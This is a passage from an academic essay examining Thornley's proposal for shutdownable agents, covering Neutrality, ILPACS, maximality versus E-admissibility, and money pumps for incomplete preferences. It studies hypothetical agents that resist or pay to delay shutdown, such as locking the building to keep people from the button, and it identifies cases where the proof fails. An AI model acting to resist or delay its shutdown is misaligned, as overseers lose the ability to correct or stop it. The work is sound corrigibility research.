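| H⁻ | 0 (probability 0.1) | 9 (probability 0.9) |

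By Neutrality, the agent prefers G to G⁻, because G is better given a short run and no worse given a long one. It prefers H to H⁻ for the mirror-image reason. Suppose it has no preference between G and H, as seems reasonable if an extra paperclip matters equally in short and long runs. ILPACS then implies that it prefers an even mixture of G and H to an even mixture of G⁻ and H⁻. But the mixture of G and H yields an average of 5 paperclips given either length, while the mixture of G⁻ and H⁻ yields 8.1. Neutrality implies the opposite preference, and so does every completion, since both mixtures make a short run exactly as likely as a long one. (Statisticians will recognise Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.)

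The repair is easy because the proof of Neutrality uses ILPACS only for parts that each have a single length, so we can restrict the condition to such parts and keep the proof. But the restricted condition is close to Neutrality itself, so the argument for Neutrality then depends on whether the ice cream wheel is a good analogy for run lengths, and on any other reasons we have to expect that agents will not give anything up to change the odds.

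### Will competent agents satisfy ILPACS?

Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy ILPACS by default, and he gives two reasons besides the wheel.

One argument for ILPACS is about coherence. On Mondays, the shop lets you choose a flavour or spin the wheel. On Tuesdays, you have to spin, but you can bribe the server to make some flavours more likely. Someone who violates ILPACS here would be willing to spin on Monday and to bribe the server on Tuesday. This seems incoherent, because someone who likes one flavour enough to pay for a better chance of getting it on Tuesday has no reason to leave it to the wheel on Monday, when they could just choose it.

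This question has more force against someone who always bribes the server to favour mint than against someone who follows the unanimity rule. The second person has no settled view on how mint compares with pistachio. She could settle it so that mint is worth $5 more, which would make it worthwhile to pay a dollar to raise the chance of mint from 0.5 to 0.9, or so that pistachio is worth $5 more. So she sometimes bribes the server for mint, sometimes for pistachio, and sometimes not at all.

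This can be wasteful, however. If she bribes him for mint half the time and for pistachio the other half, she pays a dollar at every visit for the same odds a free spin would have given her. I think this is the best argument for ILPACS, but it applies only when the agent can pay to move the odds in both directions. Suppose an agent can pay to delay shutdown but not to hasten it. If it picks at random between Allow and Resist, it has even odds of a short and a long run. No free option, including doing nothing, would give it those odds, so its behaviour isn't wasteful in the same way.

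Thornley's other reason is that training will push agents towards ILPACS. An agent that fetches coffee might pick at random between two identical cups. Its user doesn't mind, so training won't discourage this. But if the barista were going to hand over one of the cups at random, and the agent bribed him to favour the right-hand one, it would be spending the user's money on something the user doesn't care about, so training would discourage the bribe. More generally, Thornley argues, if a trained agent picks at random between two lotteries, its user probably has no preference between them either, and won't want it to use resources to shift the odds.

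The inference works for identical coffee cups but is doubtful for run lengths. An agent that satisfies POST picks at random between short and long runs because its developers trained it to, even though its users may care how long it runs. A user whose agent earns money may well want it to spend a dollar to stay on for a profitable afternoon. Training that rewards the agent for the user's profits over whole runs, without correcting for their length, could teach it to make such payments. The agent is also indifferent between the identical cups, so learning not to pay for the right-hand one might not teach it how to treat outcomes with a preferential gap between them.

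Developers can answer this by giving the agent less reward when it accepts a loss to change the time of shutdown. That may well work, but they would then be training Neutrality directly, and the derivation would mainly be a reason to hope that the training generalises.

### Rival principles for gaps

Some principles in the literature on incomplete preferences lead to the opposite conclusion from ILPACS. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied one that they call Vagueness Sure Thing. Lederman states it this way: if there is a gap between f₁ and g₁, and another between f₂ and g₂, then there is also a gap between any mixture of f₁ and f₂ and the mixture of g₁ and g₂ in the same proportions.

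This applies directly to the paperclip example:

- Allow is 0.9 of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and 0.1 of ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩.
- Resist is 0.9 of ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ and 0.1 of ⟨0, shutdown⟩.

The two trajectories with weight 0.9 differ in length, and so do the two with weight 0.1. Each pair therefore has a gap, and Vagueness Sure Thing implies a gap between Allow and Resist. An agent that satisfied this principle would not reliably choose Allow.

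But the principle also rules out preferences that the agent should obviously have. Suppose one gamble is a fair coin flip between ⟨2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨2, 2, shutdown⟩, and another is a fair coin flip between ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, shutdown⟩. Both give the same chance of a short run, but the first yields 2 paperclips instead of 1 in a short run and 4 instead of 3 in a long run, so it stochastically dominates the second. Vagueness Sure Thing still implies a gap, because we can pair ⟨2, shutdown⟩ with ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨2, 2, shutdown⟩ with ⟨1, shutdown⟩, and the trajectories in each pair differ in length. Lederman makes the same point about preferential gaps in general.

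The philosopher Caspar Hare formulated a related principle, Recognition, while discussing the opaque sweetening puzzle. Tarsney and colleagues call its main idea Statewise Negative Dominance. It says that one gamble is not better overall than another if there is no state in which its prize is at least as good as the other's. A state is a way the world might be, such as the coin landing heads. In some versions of the paperclip case, Statewise Negative Dominance also conflicts with Neutrality. Suppose Resist would lead to a long run in every state where Allow would lead to a short one, and vice versa. The two options then yield trajectories of different lengths in every state, and Statewise Negative Dominance implies that Allow is not better.

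Miriam Schoenfield and Ryan Doody are among those who accept Statewise Negative Dominance. Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject it. Bader stresses that it conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. The coin-toss gambles above illustrate this conflict if the same toss settles both. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) is a more recent paper on the subject.

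So anyone who rejects ILPACS because of these principles must also give up Stochastic Dominance, which is a serious drawback. The unanimity rule is a better basis for an objection because it satisfies Stochastic Dominance, is the standard treatment of gaps, and leaves the agent with no preference between Allow and Resist. I don't see how to show that an agent following it would be irrational in a single choice. This may not matter much for Thornley's purposes, since he needs only that developers can build agents that satisfy ILPACS, not that rationality requires it.

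### Lotteries that partly share lengths

The full condition Thornley wants is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL). Negative Dominance covers pairs of lotteries with no lengths in common, but not pairs that share only some lengths, such as a lottery that could lead to 1 or 2 timesteps and one that leads to 1 for certain.

Suppose the agent wants to make money for its user and has two options. The first yields $3 in a short run for certain. The second yields $2 in a short run with probability 2/3 and $5 in a long run with probability 1/3. The agent prefers the $3 to the $2, and it has no preference between the $3 and the $5 because the runs differ in length. By the agent's own preferences, the first option will probably turn out better than the second and can't turn out worse, so you might expect the agent to prefer it.

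Thornley rules out such a preference with two more conditions. Acyclicity is that the agent's preferences never go in a circle. Non-Arbitrariness concerns prospects, which specify the trajectory that results in each state. If the agent has a preference between any two lotteries that partly share lengths, then for some small probability ε it prefers one prospect to another whenever

1. it prefers the trajectory of the one to that of the other in states with a total probability of at least 1 − ε, and
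2. there is no state in which it has the opposite preference.

The idea is that pairs like this are ideal candidates for a preference. If the agent had preferences between some partly overlapping lotteries but not between these, its preferences would be arbitrary.

Now consider six prospects and three equally likely states:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
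| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A yields a dollar more than B in two states, and in the third they lead to trajectories of different lengths. Each later prospect compares in the same way with the one below it, and F with A. If ε is large enough for two states out of three to suffice, Non-Arbitrariness implies that the agent prefers every prospect to the next one down the table, and the last prospect to the first. That is a cycle, which Acyclicity forbids. Thornley says that adding more states and trajectories produces a similar cycle for any smaller ε. The agent therefore has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

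Two steps of this cycle follow from Neutrality alone. B and C give positive probability to the same lengths, and B is better given each length, yielding $2 rather than $1 in a short run and $5 rather than $4 in a long one. The same is true of E and F. The other four steps compare lotteries that share only one length. So if we extended Neutrality to partly overlapping lotteries in the obvious way, the agent's preferences would form a cycle. This is another reason to restrict Neutrality to lotteries over the same lengths, besides avoiding undefined comparisons.

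Non-Arbitrariness is the least obvious of these conditions, since an agent might have a few stray preferences between partly overlapping lotteries without being any worse for them. But the proof of Neutrality doesn't rely on Non-Arbitrariness or Acyclicity. It requires only that the agent has no preference between different-length parts of a lottery, which follows from POST and Negative Dominance. And if Thornley is right that competent agents in the wider world always choose between same-length lotteries, the agent won't face partly overlapping ones there.

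### Petersen's shorter route

Thornley reports unpublished work in which Petersen derives Neutrality from POST and a single condition, Comparability Class Dominance. A trajectory's comparability class contains every trajectory except those separated from it by a gap, meaning that the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Under the condition, roughly, the agent prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y given each comparability class and strictly prefers X given at least one.

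If an agent that satisfies POST has complete preferences within each length, each comparability class consists of all the trajectories of one length, so Comparability Class Dominance amounts to Neutrality. This argument is shorter than the one through ILPACS and avoids the problem with mixed parts that arose with G and H. But it is less independent, because someone who doubts that the agent should ignore the probabilities of different lengths will also doubt that it should ignore the probabilities of different classes.

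The condition is also hard to apply to ordinary gaps in preference. You may have no preference between pistachio and plain mint, yet prefer both to mint with raisins. Pistachio and plain mint are then both in the class of mint with raisins, but neither is in the other's class. The classes therefore overlap and don't divide the possible outcomes into separate cases. In POST the classes don't overlap, because every trajectory has exactly one length.

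### The price is Independence

An agent that satisfies Neutrality violates Independence. Thornley proves this with three lotteries:

- X gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8 and ⟨1, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2.
- Y gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2 and ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8.
- Z gives ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain.

Assume the agent ranks lotteries within each length by their expected totals. Given the shorter length, X and Y both yield 1. Given the longer length, X yields 6 and Y yields 5. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X.

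Now mix each of them half and half with Z, as if a fair coin decided whether the agent got Z. Given the shorter length, both mixtures still yield 1. For the longer length, we have to average over all the ways in which a long run could come about:

- The mixture of X and Z gives a total of 6 with probability 0.1 and a total of 1 with probability 0.5. Given a long run, the average is (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6, or about 1.83.
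- The mixture of Y and Z gives a total of 5 with probability 0.4 and a total of 1 with probability 0.5. Given a long run, the average is (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9, or about 2.78.

The agent now prefers the mixture that contains Y. By Independence, its preference for X over Y should have carried over to the mixtures.

The reversal happens because Z always leads to a poor long run. X seldom leads to a long run, so when we mix it with Z, most of the long runs are poor ones. Y often leads to a good long run, which keeps the average up in its mixture with Z. When the agent compares X with Y directly, it ignores that Y makes a long run four times as likely. In the mixtures, the agent can't ignore this difference because it affects the average given a long run.

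This matters because choosing Y resembles resisting shutdown. Compared with X, Y gives up 1 at the first timestep of a long run and raises the chance of a long run from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets Z or a choice between X and Y. Before the toss, the agent would rather be committed to Y, but if it gets the choice, it will choose X. Violating Independence also exposes an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it worse off.

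No variant of the unanimity rule could have produced Neutrality either, because Neutrality is incompatible with Independence. Lederman points out that every representation by a set of expected utility functions implies Independence, and leaving out some of the completions or weighting lengths differently within them would not change that. His own theory also gives up Independence, so Thornley is not alone in thinking that an agent with preferential gaps could do without it. But Lederman gives it up to avoid a conflict with Negative Dominance, and under POST there is no such conflict. Thornley's agent could satisfy both principles if it were allowed to pick at random between Allow and Resist, so it violates Independence because it is made to choose Allow reliably.

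## Is maximality needed, or E-admissibility, or something weaker?

Neutrality settles the choice between Allow and Resist when the agent has only those two options. Most agents will have many more, and pairwise preferences don't determine what an agent does when it has more options. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose a small slice over a medium one. If the host adds a large slice, the same guest will choose the medium one. An agent could likewise choose Allow whenever the only alternative is Resist, but choose Resist when a third option is available. Thornley's definition of preference allows this because it covers only choices between two options.

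The argument therefore needs a choice rule for what an agent may choose from a menu of any size, given its preferences between pairs of options. Thornley uses a version of maximality, and the main alternative is E-admissibility. But a weaker rule is enough for his purposes, namely that the agent never chooses a dominated option, meaning one that Neutrality ranks below another available option.

### Maximal options and E-admissible options

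The most familiar choice rule is to pick an optimal option, one that is at least as good as every other. An agent with preferential gaps may not have an optimal option. For example, an agent that satisfies POST weakly prefers neither ⟨2, shutdown⟩ nor ⟨2, 2, shutdown⟩ to the other, so neither is optimal.

The economist Amartya Sen argues in his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice* that this need not be a problem, because we can finish reasoning about a choice once we have found a maximal option, one that we don't judge to be worse than any other. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) says that one reason such options matter is that we may have to choose before we have finished comparing the alternatives. He also discusses preferences that depend on the process of choosing, which could include the guest's concern for manners.

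The statistician Peter Walley developed maximality for agents that are unsure of the probabilities. We can represent such an agent by a set of probability functions rather than one. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003), the agent prefers option f to option g if f has the greater expected utility on every function in the set. An option is maximal if the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) derives the same preferences from prices, so that the agent prefers f to g if it would pay a positive amount to receive f's payoff minus g's.

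E-admissibility comes from Isaac Levi, and the E stands for expectation. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, he allows for a set of permissible probability functions and a set of permissible utility functions. An option is E-admissible if it is best in expectation on the whole menu under at least one permissible pair of functions, one from each set. Levi holds that a rational agent should choose only E-admissible options and may then use further tests to narrow them down. His definition suits Thornley's agent well because that agent has definite probabilities, and the gaps in its preferences come from its values.

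Every E-admissible option is maximal, but the reverse is false. Schervish and colleagues show this with three options and two possible states of the world, where the probability of state 1 lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75:

- f pays 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.
- g pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.
- h pays 0.4 in both states.

f has a greater expected utility than h if the probability of state 1 is above 0.4, and a lower one if it is below 0.4. The same is true of g and h, with state 2 in place of state 1. No option has a greater expected utility than another across the whole range of probabilities, so all three are maximal. But h isn't E-admissible, because the better of f and g always has an expected utility of at least 0.5.

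Maximality compares h with f and g separately, and neither comparison excludes h. E-admissibility compares h with both at once, so preferences between pairs can't fully capture it. Arguments from sure loss don't favour either rule. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under both, bets the agent would be required to accept individually can't combine into a certain loss.

### From Neutrality to not resisting

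Thornley's version, which he calls Maximality, has two clauses. In every situation, the agent

1. never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available lottery to it, and
2. chooses at random among the lotteries that remain.

With only two options, this adds nothing to his definition of preference. It is meant to extend the same pattern to larger menus. It also goes further than Walley's rule, which determines which options are permissible but not how the agent picks among them.

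Thornley uses Maximality to prove that a neutral agent never resists shutdown in any situation where ReSIC is true. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any such situation, and any available way of resisting, R.
2. By ReSIC, there is an available way of allowing shutdown, A, that meets Neutrality's three requirements when compared with R.
3. By Neutrality, the agent would reliably choose A over R if they were its only options. It therefore prefers A to R.
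4. A is available, so by the first clause of Maximality the agent doesn't choose R, whatever else is on the menu.

The same reasoning applies to every other way of resisting, although the better alternative may differ each time. Thornley notes that a parallel result holds for causing shutdown. If each way of seeking shutdown has an available alternative that Neutrality ranks above it, the agent never seeks shutdown.

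The proof shows only that the agent doesn't choose R. The agent might not choose A either, because A could be worse than some other way of allowing shutdown. If the agent's rankings within each length are transitive, a finite menu of same-length lotteries always has at least one undominated option. Where ReSIC is true, no undominated option is a way of resisting shutdown. On an infinite menu, every option might have a slightly better alternative, in which case the rule would permit none of them.

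None of the four steps uses random choice. The ban on dispreferred options is also broader than the proof requires, because the proof uses only the preference that Neutrality supplies. The weaker rule of never choosing a dominated option is therefore enough. An agent could satisfy it by choosing at random among the undominated options, taking the first one on a list, or asking its user to pick. None of these agents would resist shutdown where ReSIC is true.

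We could weaken the rule further by applying it only to dominated ways of resisting. The proof would still work, but developers would have to teach the agent what counts as resisting, which Thornley's proposal is designed not to rely on. A general ban on dominated options avoids this requirement. It is also natural to expect a competent agent to avoid such options, since choosing one gets the agent less of what it wants given at least one trajectory length and no more given any other.

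However, "never" is a strict condition, because the proof concerns an agent whose probability of taking a dominated way of resisting is exactly zero. An agent that samples its actions may leave a small probability on options it would do better to avoid. If it takes a dominated way of resisting with probability 0.0001 per choice, it will resist once in every 10,000 such choices on average.

### Two sets of completions

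Whether E-admissibility stops Thornley's agent from resisting depends on which completions we use. We could use the expected utility functions consistent with POST. In the paperclip example, some of these weight every paperclip equally and rank Resist first, while others give a large bonus to short runs and rank Allow first, so both options are E-admissible.

Maximality does no better with these completions, because under the unanimity rule the agent has no preference between the two options, and both are maximal. The problem is that the agent lacks Neutrality, which a choice rule can't supply.

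We can't fix this by assuming Neutrality and then keeping only the expected utility functions that agree with all the agent's preferences. A neutral agent violates Independence, so no such functions exist.

A different kind of completion works better. Let Uₙ(X) be the expected utility of lottery X given a run of length *n*, and give each length a positive weight wₙ. The score of X is then

Σ wₙUₙ(X).

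The weights are the same for every option on the menu. An ordinary expected utility calculation instead multiplies the expected utility given each length by that length's probability, which the agent's choice can change. Any set of positive weights gives a complete ranking of lotteries over the same lengths.

In the paperclip example, Allow yields 1 given a short run and 3 given a long one, while Resist yields 0 and 2. If the short run has weight w₁ and the long run has weight w₂, Allow scores w₁ + 3w₂ and Resist scores 2w₂. Allow's lead is w₁ + w₂, which is always positive, so Resist is not best on any weighting.

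The same holds whenever one option dominates another. If A is at least as good as R given every length and better given at least one, then A scores higher than R on every positive weighting. R can't be best on any such weighting, so it isn't E-admissible. An agent that chooses only E-admissible options in this sense therefore never chooses a dominated option, and it never resists where ReSIC is true.

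The weights have to be positive for this to work. Suppose Allow yields 1 given a short run and 3 given a long one, while Resist yields 1 and 2. If the long run could have zero weight, the two options would tie, and Resist would count as one of the best.

E-admissibility is thus sufficient, but stronger than necessary, because it can also exclude options that nothing dominates. This happens only on menus of three or more options. If the only options are A and R, and A doesn't dominate R, then R is E-admissible. Either R is better given some length, and a large enough weight on that length makes R best, or the two are equally good given every length, and they tie on every weighting.

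Interval dominance, another rule for agents with gaps covered in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, is too weak for Thornley's argument because it doesn't always exclude dominated options. It excludes an option only if that option's highest possible expected value is below the lowest possible expected value of some other option. In the paperclip example, if we scale the weights to add to 1, Allow's score ranges from 1 to 3 and Resist's from 0 to 2. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance doesn't exclude Resist, even though Allow is better given either length.

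Another rule, Γ-maximin, ranks each option by its lowest expected value. It fails when Allow yields 1 in the short trajectory and 3 in the long one, while Resist yields 1 and 2. As the weight on the short trajectory approaches 1, both expected values approach 1, so the rule ranks the options equally even though Resist does worse in the long trajectory. Schervish and colleagues note that, more generally, Γ-maximin may fail to exclude an option that is worse on every function in a set if the set is not closed, meaning that it leaves out some of its boundary. The set of positive weightings is not closed because it leaves out the weightings that give some length no weight.

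### Three options

Here is an invented example in which maximality and E-admissibility come apart. An agent has two ways of allowing shutdown and one way of resisting it. All three leave both a short and a long run possible, and the numbers are expected utilities given each length:

| | Given a short run | Given a long run | Probability of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow early | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
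| Allow late | 0 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Resist | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Allow early puts the agent's effort into work that produces results at once, and Allow late puts it into work that produces results only in a long run. The zero point within each length is arbitrary, so the zeros don't mean that the agent achieves nothing. Adding 10 to every number in the long-run column wouldn't change how Neutrality or any weighting ranks the options.

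Neutrality doesn't rank any of these options above another. Allow early is better than Resist given a short run and worse given a long run, and Allow late is the other way round. If the agent has no further preferences between them, all three are maximal.

However, Resist is not best on any weighting. Let *w* be the weight on the short run and 1 − *w* the weight on the long run. Allow early scores 4*w*, Allow late scores 4(1 − *w*), and Resist scores 1.5. For any *w*, at least one of the allowing options scores 2 or more, so E-admissibility excludes Resist.

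ReSIC requires a single way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good as Resist given both lengths. No option here meets that requirement, so ReSIC is false and Thornley's proof doesn't apply. Under his version of maximality, the agent will sometimes resist, and the weaker rule also permits it to resist.

This seems to favour E-admissibility, since an agent that chooses Resist makes a choice that would be wrong however it settled the relative importance of short and long runs. However, Resist is a hedge that guarantees a moderate result at either length, while each of the allowing options risks a very poor one. With the numbers in the table, Γ-maximin would select Resist every time, since its lowest score is 1.5 and the lowest scores of the others approach 0. But this depends on the arbitrary zero points. If 10 were added to the long-run column, the rule would select Allow early, whose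 lowest score would then approach 4.

Thornley's resource argument suggests that such cases will be uncommon, because the agent will usually have a fourth option. It could carry out the same plan as in Resist, without the resistance, and put the resources it saves into its ordinary work. Suppose this yields 1.6 given either length. The fourth option then dominates Resist, so ReSIC is true again and even the weaker rule excludes Resist. E-admissibility would also exclude the fourth option, since that option never scores as much as 2, but this doesn't make the agent easier to shut down.

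The example is realistic only if resisting itself produces some of the benefit. Perhaps the agent can lock the building, which keeps out both thieves and anyone coming to press the button. It then has no equally good plan that leaves the button accessible. Training the agent to dislike resisting would help only if the aversion were fairly strong. In this example, the aversion would have to lower both of Resist's numbers by at least 1.5. Lowering them by 0.5 would leave Resist undominated.

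### Tossing a coin

The agent could also toss a coin between Allow early and Allow late. Both options give the same probability of a long run, so the toss yields an average of 2 given either length. This dominates Resist, which yields 1.5. If the agent can toss a coin without lowering these yields, and the toss counts as a way of allowing shutdown, ReSIC is true after all.

This is an instance of a more general result. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when the agent can choose any mixture of its options and the set of probability functions is closed. Schervish and colleagues extended the result to open sets, as long as the mixtures come from a finite list of options. Their extension is relevant here because the positive weightings that add to 1 form an open set. They also showed that the two rules can differ if the set is neither open nor closed.

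Both results assume that the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. For a neutral agent, this is guaranteed only if the parts make each length equally likely. Suppose instead that Allow early leads to a long run with probability 0.9 and Allow late leads to one with probability 0.1. Most short runs then come from Allow late, which does badly in them, and most long runs come from Allow early, which does badly in those. Given a short run, the coin toss yields

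(0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0)/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4,

and it yields 0.4 given a long run as well. The toss no longer dominates Resist, and Resist now dominates the toss.

This is awkward for E-admissibility too. The probabilities don't affect the scores, so the rule still excludes Resist when the menu contains only the original three options. But if the agent then picks at random between the two allowing options, its behaviour amounts to the coin toss, which is worse than Resist given either length. E-admissibility therefore keeps the neutral agent from resisting in this case, even though the agent would rather commit to Resist than pick at random.

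### A stricter version of maximality

Even without weightings, an agent can use a choice rule that excludes more options than maximality does. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses Strong Maximality, a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first eliminates every option to which it prefers another. It then eliminates any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and an eliminated one.

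For example, suppose that allowing shutdown yields 3 whether the run is short or long. One way of resisting yields 2 in both cases, and another yields 4 if the run is short and 0 if it is long. Neutrality ranks allowing shutdown above the first way of resisting but not above the second. If the agent is indifferent between the two ways of resisting, Strong Maximality eliminates both, whereas ordinary maximality eliminates only the first.

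This requires preferences that aren't transitive, because the agent prefers allowing shutdown to one way of resisting it and is indifferent between the two ways of resisting, but doesn't prefer allowing shutdown to the second way. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the extra step never eliminates anything. Strong Maximality is therefore a safeguard for agents with slightly irregular preferences. Thornley's proof works unchanged under Strong Maximality, because Strong Maximality includes the ban on dispreferred options.

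### What random choice adds and what it costs

The proof doesn't need the random-choice clause, but the clause connects the agent's behaviour on larger menus to POST. Suppose an agent can choose between ⟨1, shutdown⟩, ⟨2, shutdown⟩, ⟨2, 2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨2, 2, 2, shutdown⟩. It prefers the second to the first, so it never chooses ⟨1, shutdown⟩. The clause then requires it to choose at random among the remaining three, which all have different lengths.

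Without this clause, an agent could choose at random between any two lengths but always take the longest trajectory when it has three or more to choose from. It would still satisfy POST, which concerns only pairs. But we wouldn't call this agent neutral about when it shuts down, and we would have less reason to expect it to refuse to accept a loss to get a longer run when the menu is large. The clause excludes this pattern and gives developers a behavior they can observe and reward.

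The drawback is that the agent gives some probability to every undominated option, including undominated ways of resisting. In the three-option example, an agent that gives each option equal odds will resist a third of the time. If it makes ten such choices independently, the chance that it resists at least once is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 percent. Thornley doesn't specify the odds, so the chance of resisting could be much lower, but it can't be zero.

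An agent that follows only the weaker rule could break ties in favour of allowing shutdown, in which case it would never choose Resist in the example, or in favour of resisting, in which case it would choose Resist every time. The random-choice clause rules out both ways of breaking ties.

Levi's theory handles the remaining options differently. Schervish and colleagues explain that he applies E-admissibility first and then considers other factors, such as how secure each option is. The order matters in the three-option example. If we measure an option's security by its lowest utility given any length, using the table's zero points, Resist is the most secure of the three. An agent that chose the most secure maximal option would therefore reliably resist, while an agent that applied E-admissibility first would exclude Resist before considering security.

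Developers could try to train E-admissibility for this reason, but they couldn't do it with choices between pairs alone. Resist is E-admissible when the only alternative is Allow early or Allow late, so the agent would have to learn to reject Resist only when both alternatives are present. A dominated option stays dominated however many options we add, so training on pairs directly teaches the comparisons the weaker rule relies on.

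### When there is only one weighting

The rules differ less as the agent's preferences become more complete. Under Neutrality alone, the agent prefers one option to another only when every positive weighting ranks it higher. Suppose further preferences restrict the weight on the short run to between 0.4 and 0.6. In the three-option example, each way of allowing shutdown then scores at least 1.6, while Resist scores 1.5. The agent therefore prefers both to Resist, so maximality excludes Resist as well. If the weight could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, each allowing option could score as little as 1.2, and Resist would still be maximal.

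Neutrality+ takes this narrowing to its limit by using only one set of weights. The relative scales of utility for different lengths are fixed during training and already include these weights, so the agent ranks same-length lotteries by adding up their expected utilities given each length. Thornley points out that the agent's preferences over same-length lotteries are then complete, although it still has preferential gaps between lotteries of different lengths.

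Maximality and E-admissibility coincide for such an agent. Each option has a single total, and an option is maximal if and only if no other option has a higher total. An option is E-admissible under the same condition, because it is then best on the agent's only completion. Such an option is also optimal in the ordinary sense, so the agent needs no special rule for gaps when all its options are same-length lotteries.

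In the three-option example, the two ways of allowing shutdown each have a total of 4, and Resist has a total of 3. The agent never resists, and it picks at random between the other two because it is indifferent between them. Different scales could break the tie, but no positive weighting makes Resist the best option.

Completeness can also make an agent resist more often. If Resist yielded 2.5 given either length, its total would be 5, and the agent with complete preferences would choose it every time. An agent that satisfied only Neutrality, and had no further preferences between these options, would choose it some of the time under Thornley's Maximality. Switching to E-admissibility wouldn't rule out Resist for either agent, since Resist would now be best when short and long runs have equal weight.

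## Do the preference gaps survive a series of choices?

A deployed agent makes thousands of choices, and a series of individually acceptable choices can leave an agent with preferential gaps worse off than when it started. If gaps make an agent vulnerable to such money pumps, a capable agent might protect itself by completing its preferences, and Thornley's theorems about complete preferences would then apply to it.

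### A money pump for gaps

Suppose an agent that satisfies POST could end up with any of three trajectories:

- A is ⟨2, shutdown⟩.
- B+ is ⟨2, 2, shutdown⟩.
- B is ⟨2, 1, shutdown⟩.

The agent prefers B+ to B and has no preference between A and either of them. It gets B+ by default. Someone offers to swap B+ for A and then, if the agent accepts, to swap A for B. Neither swap gives the agent something it likes less than what it has, so an agent that applies Thornley's Maximality one step at a time will choose at random both times. With even odds, it accepts both swaps a quarter of the time and ends up with B, though it could have kept B+ by declining the first swap. If the offers continue, with each long trajectory slightly worse than the last, the agent's losses will eventually exceed any fixed amount.

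The agent's preferences permit this loss but do not require it, so *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls the pump non-forcing. Petersen proves that if the agent follows Strong Maximality and its preferences contain no cycles of a certain kind, no series of trades with known results can force it into a loss, even if it never looks ahead. But the agent will still sometimes take losses that its preferences permit.

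### The argument that agents will close their gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite. Their example is a pair of friends, David and John, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. These are the utilities they get from three of the toppings:

| | David | John |
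|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. If they have mushroom, John vetoes switching to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes switching to pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract under which John and David each give up their veto with some probability. The contract sets the probabilities so that the pair eat anchovy as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni where they would have had mushroom.

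To put invented numbers on this, suppose the pair start with mushroom 20 percent of the time and are then offered anchovy. The other 80 percent of the time they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they veto every swap, David averages 2.6 and John 1.2. Now suppose John never vetoes and David gives up his veto a quarter of the time. They still have anchovy 80 percent of the time, but the other 20 percent is now pepperoni, and their averages rise to 2.8 and 1.4. (If David never vetoed either, his average would fall to 2.2, so the probabilities matter.)

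According to Wentworth and Lorell, a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They also argue that a utility function can represent any preferences without such a trio, and conclude that an agent which avoids dominated strategies will end up maximising utility.

Under POST, any two unequally good trajectories of one length form such a trio with any trajectory of another length. If mushroom is a poor long trajectory, anchovy a short one and pepperoni a good long one, the completed ranking puts the good long trajectory above the short one. An agent with that ranking has a reason to avoid early shutdown.

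Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch, not a full proof. They note that their agent is short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it signs the contract, and that the contract may fail if the two parties expect different offers.

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of choosing, which he calls the myopic veto rule. An agent that follows it refuses any trade that at least one of its utility functions ranks as a loss. He agrees that this rule leads to dominated strategies. Suppose an agent has B and could swap it for A, and then A for B+. It does not prefer A to B, so it refuses the first swap and never gets B+. But an agent with preference gaps could follow a different rule.

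### Rules that look beyond the current step

Thornley proposed that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. In the first pump, the agent may still swap B+ for A, but it has then turned down B+, so it refuses B. This rule requires only memory. It doesn't help an agent that has B and could reach B+ by way of A. If that agent refuses the first swap, it has never been offered B+ directly, so it has to plan ahead to make the gain.

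Resolute choice means making a plan and sticking to it. At the start of the first pump, the agent has three plans, which lead to B+, A and B. The plan that leads to B is worse than the one that leads to B+, so the agent adopts the plan for B+ or the plan for A and carries it out. For the same reason, if the agent has B and can reach B+, it rejects the plan of keeping B.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended money-pump arguments for completeness, including one for behavioural preferences. Some philosophers also argue that resolute choice is irrational, because an agent's preference between two options should not depend on what happened in the past. Thornley answers that this objection matters little to someone building an agent. An agent can clearly make a plan and stick to it, and one trained to do so doesn't need to fill its preference gaps to protect itself from money pumps.

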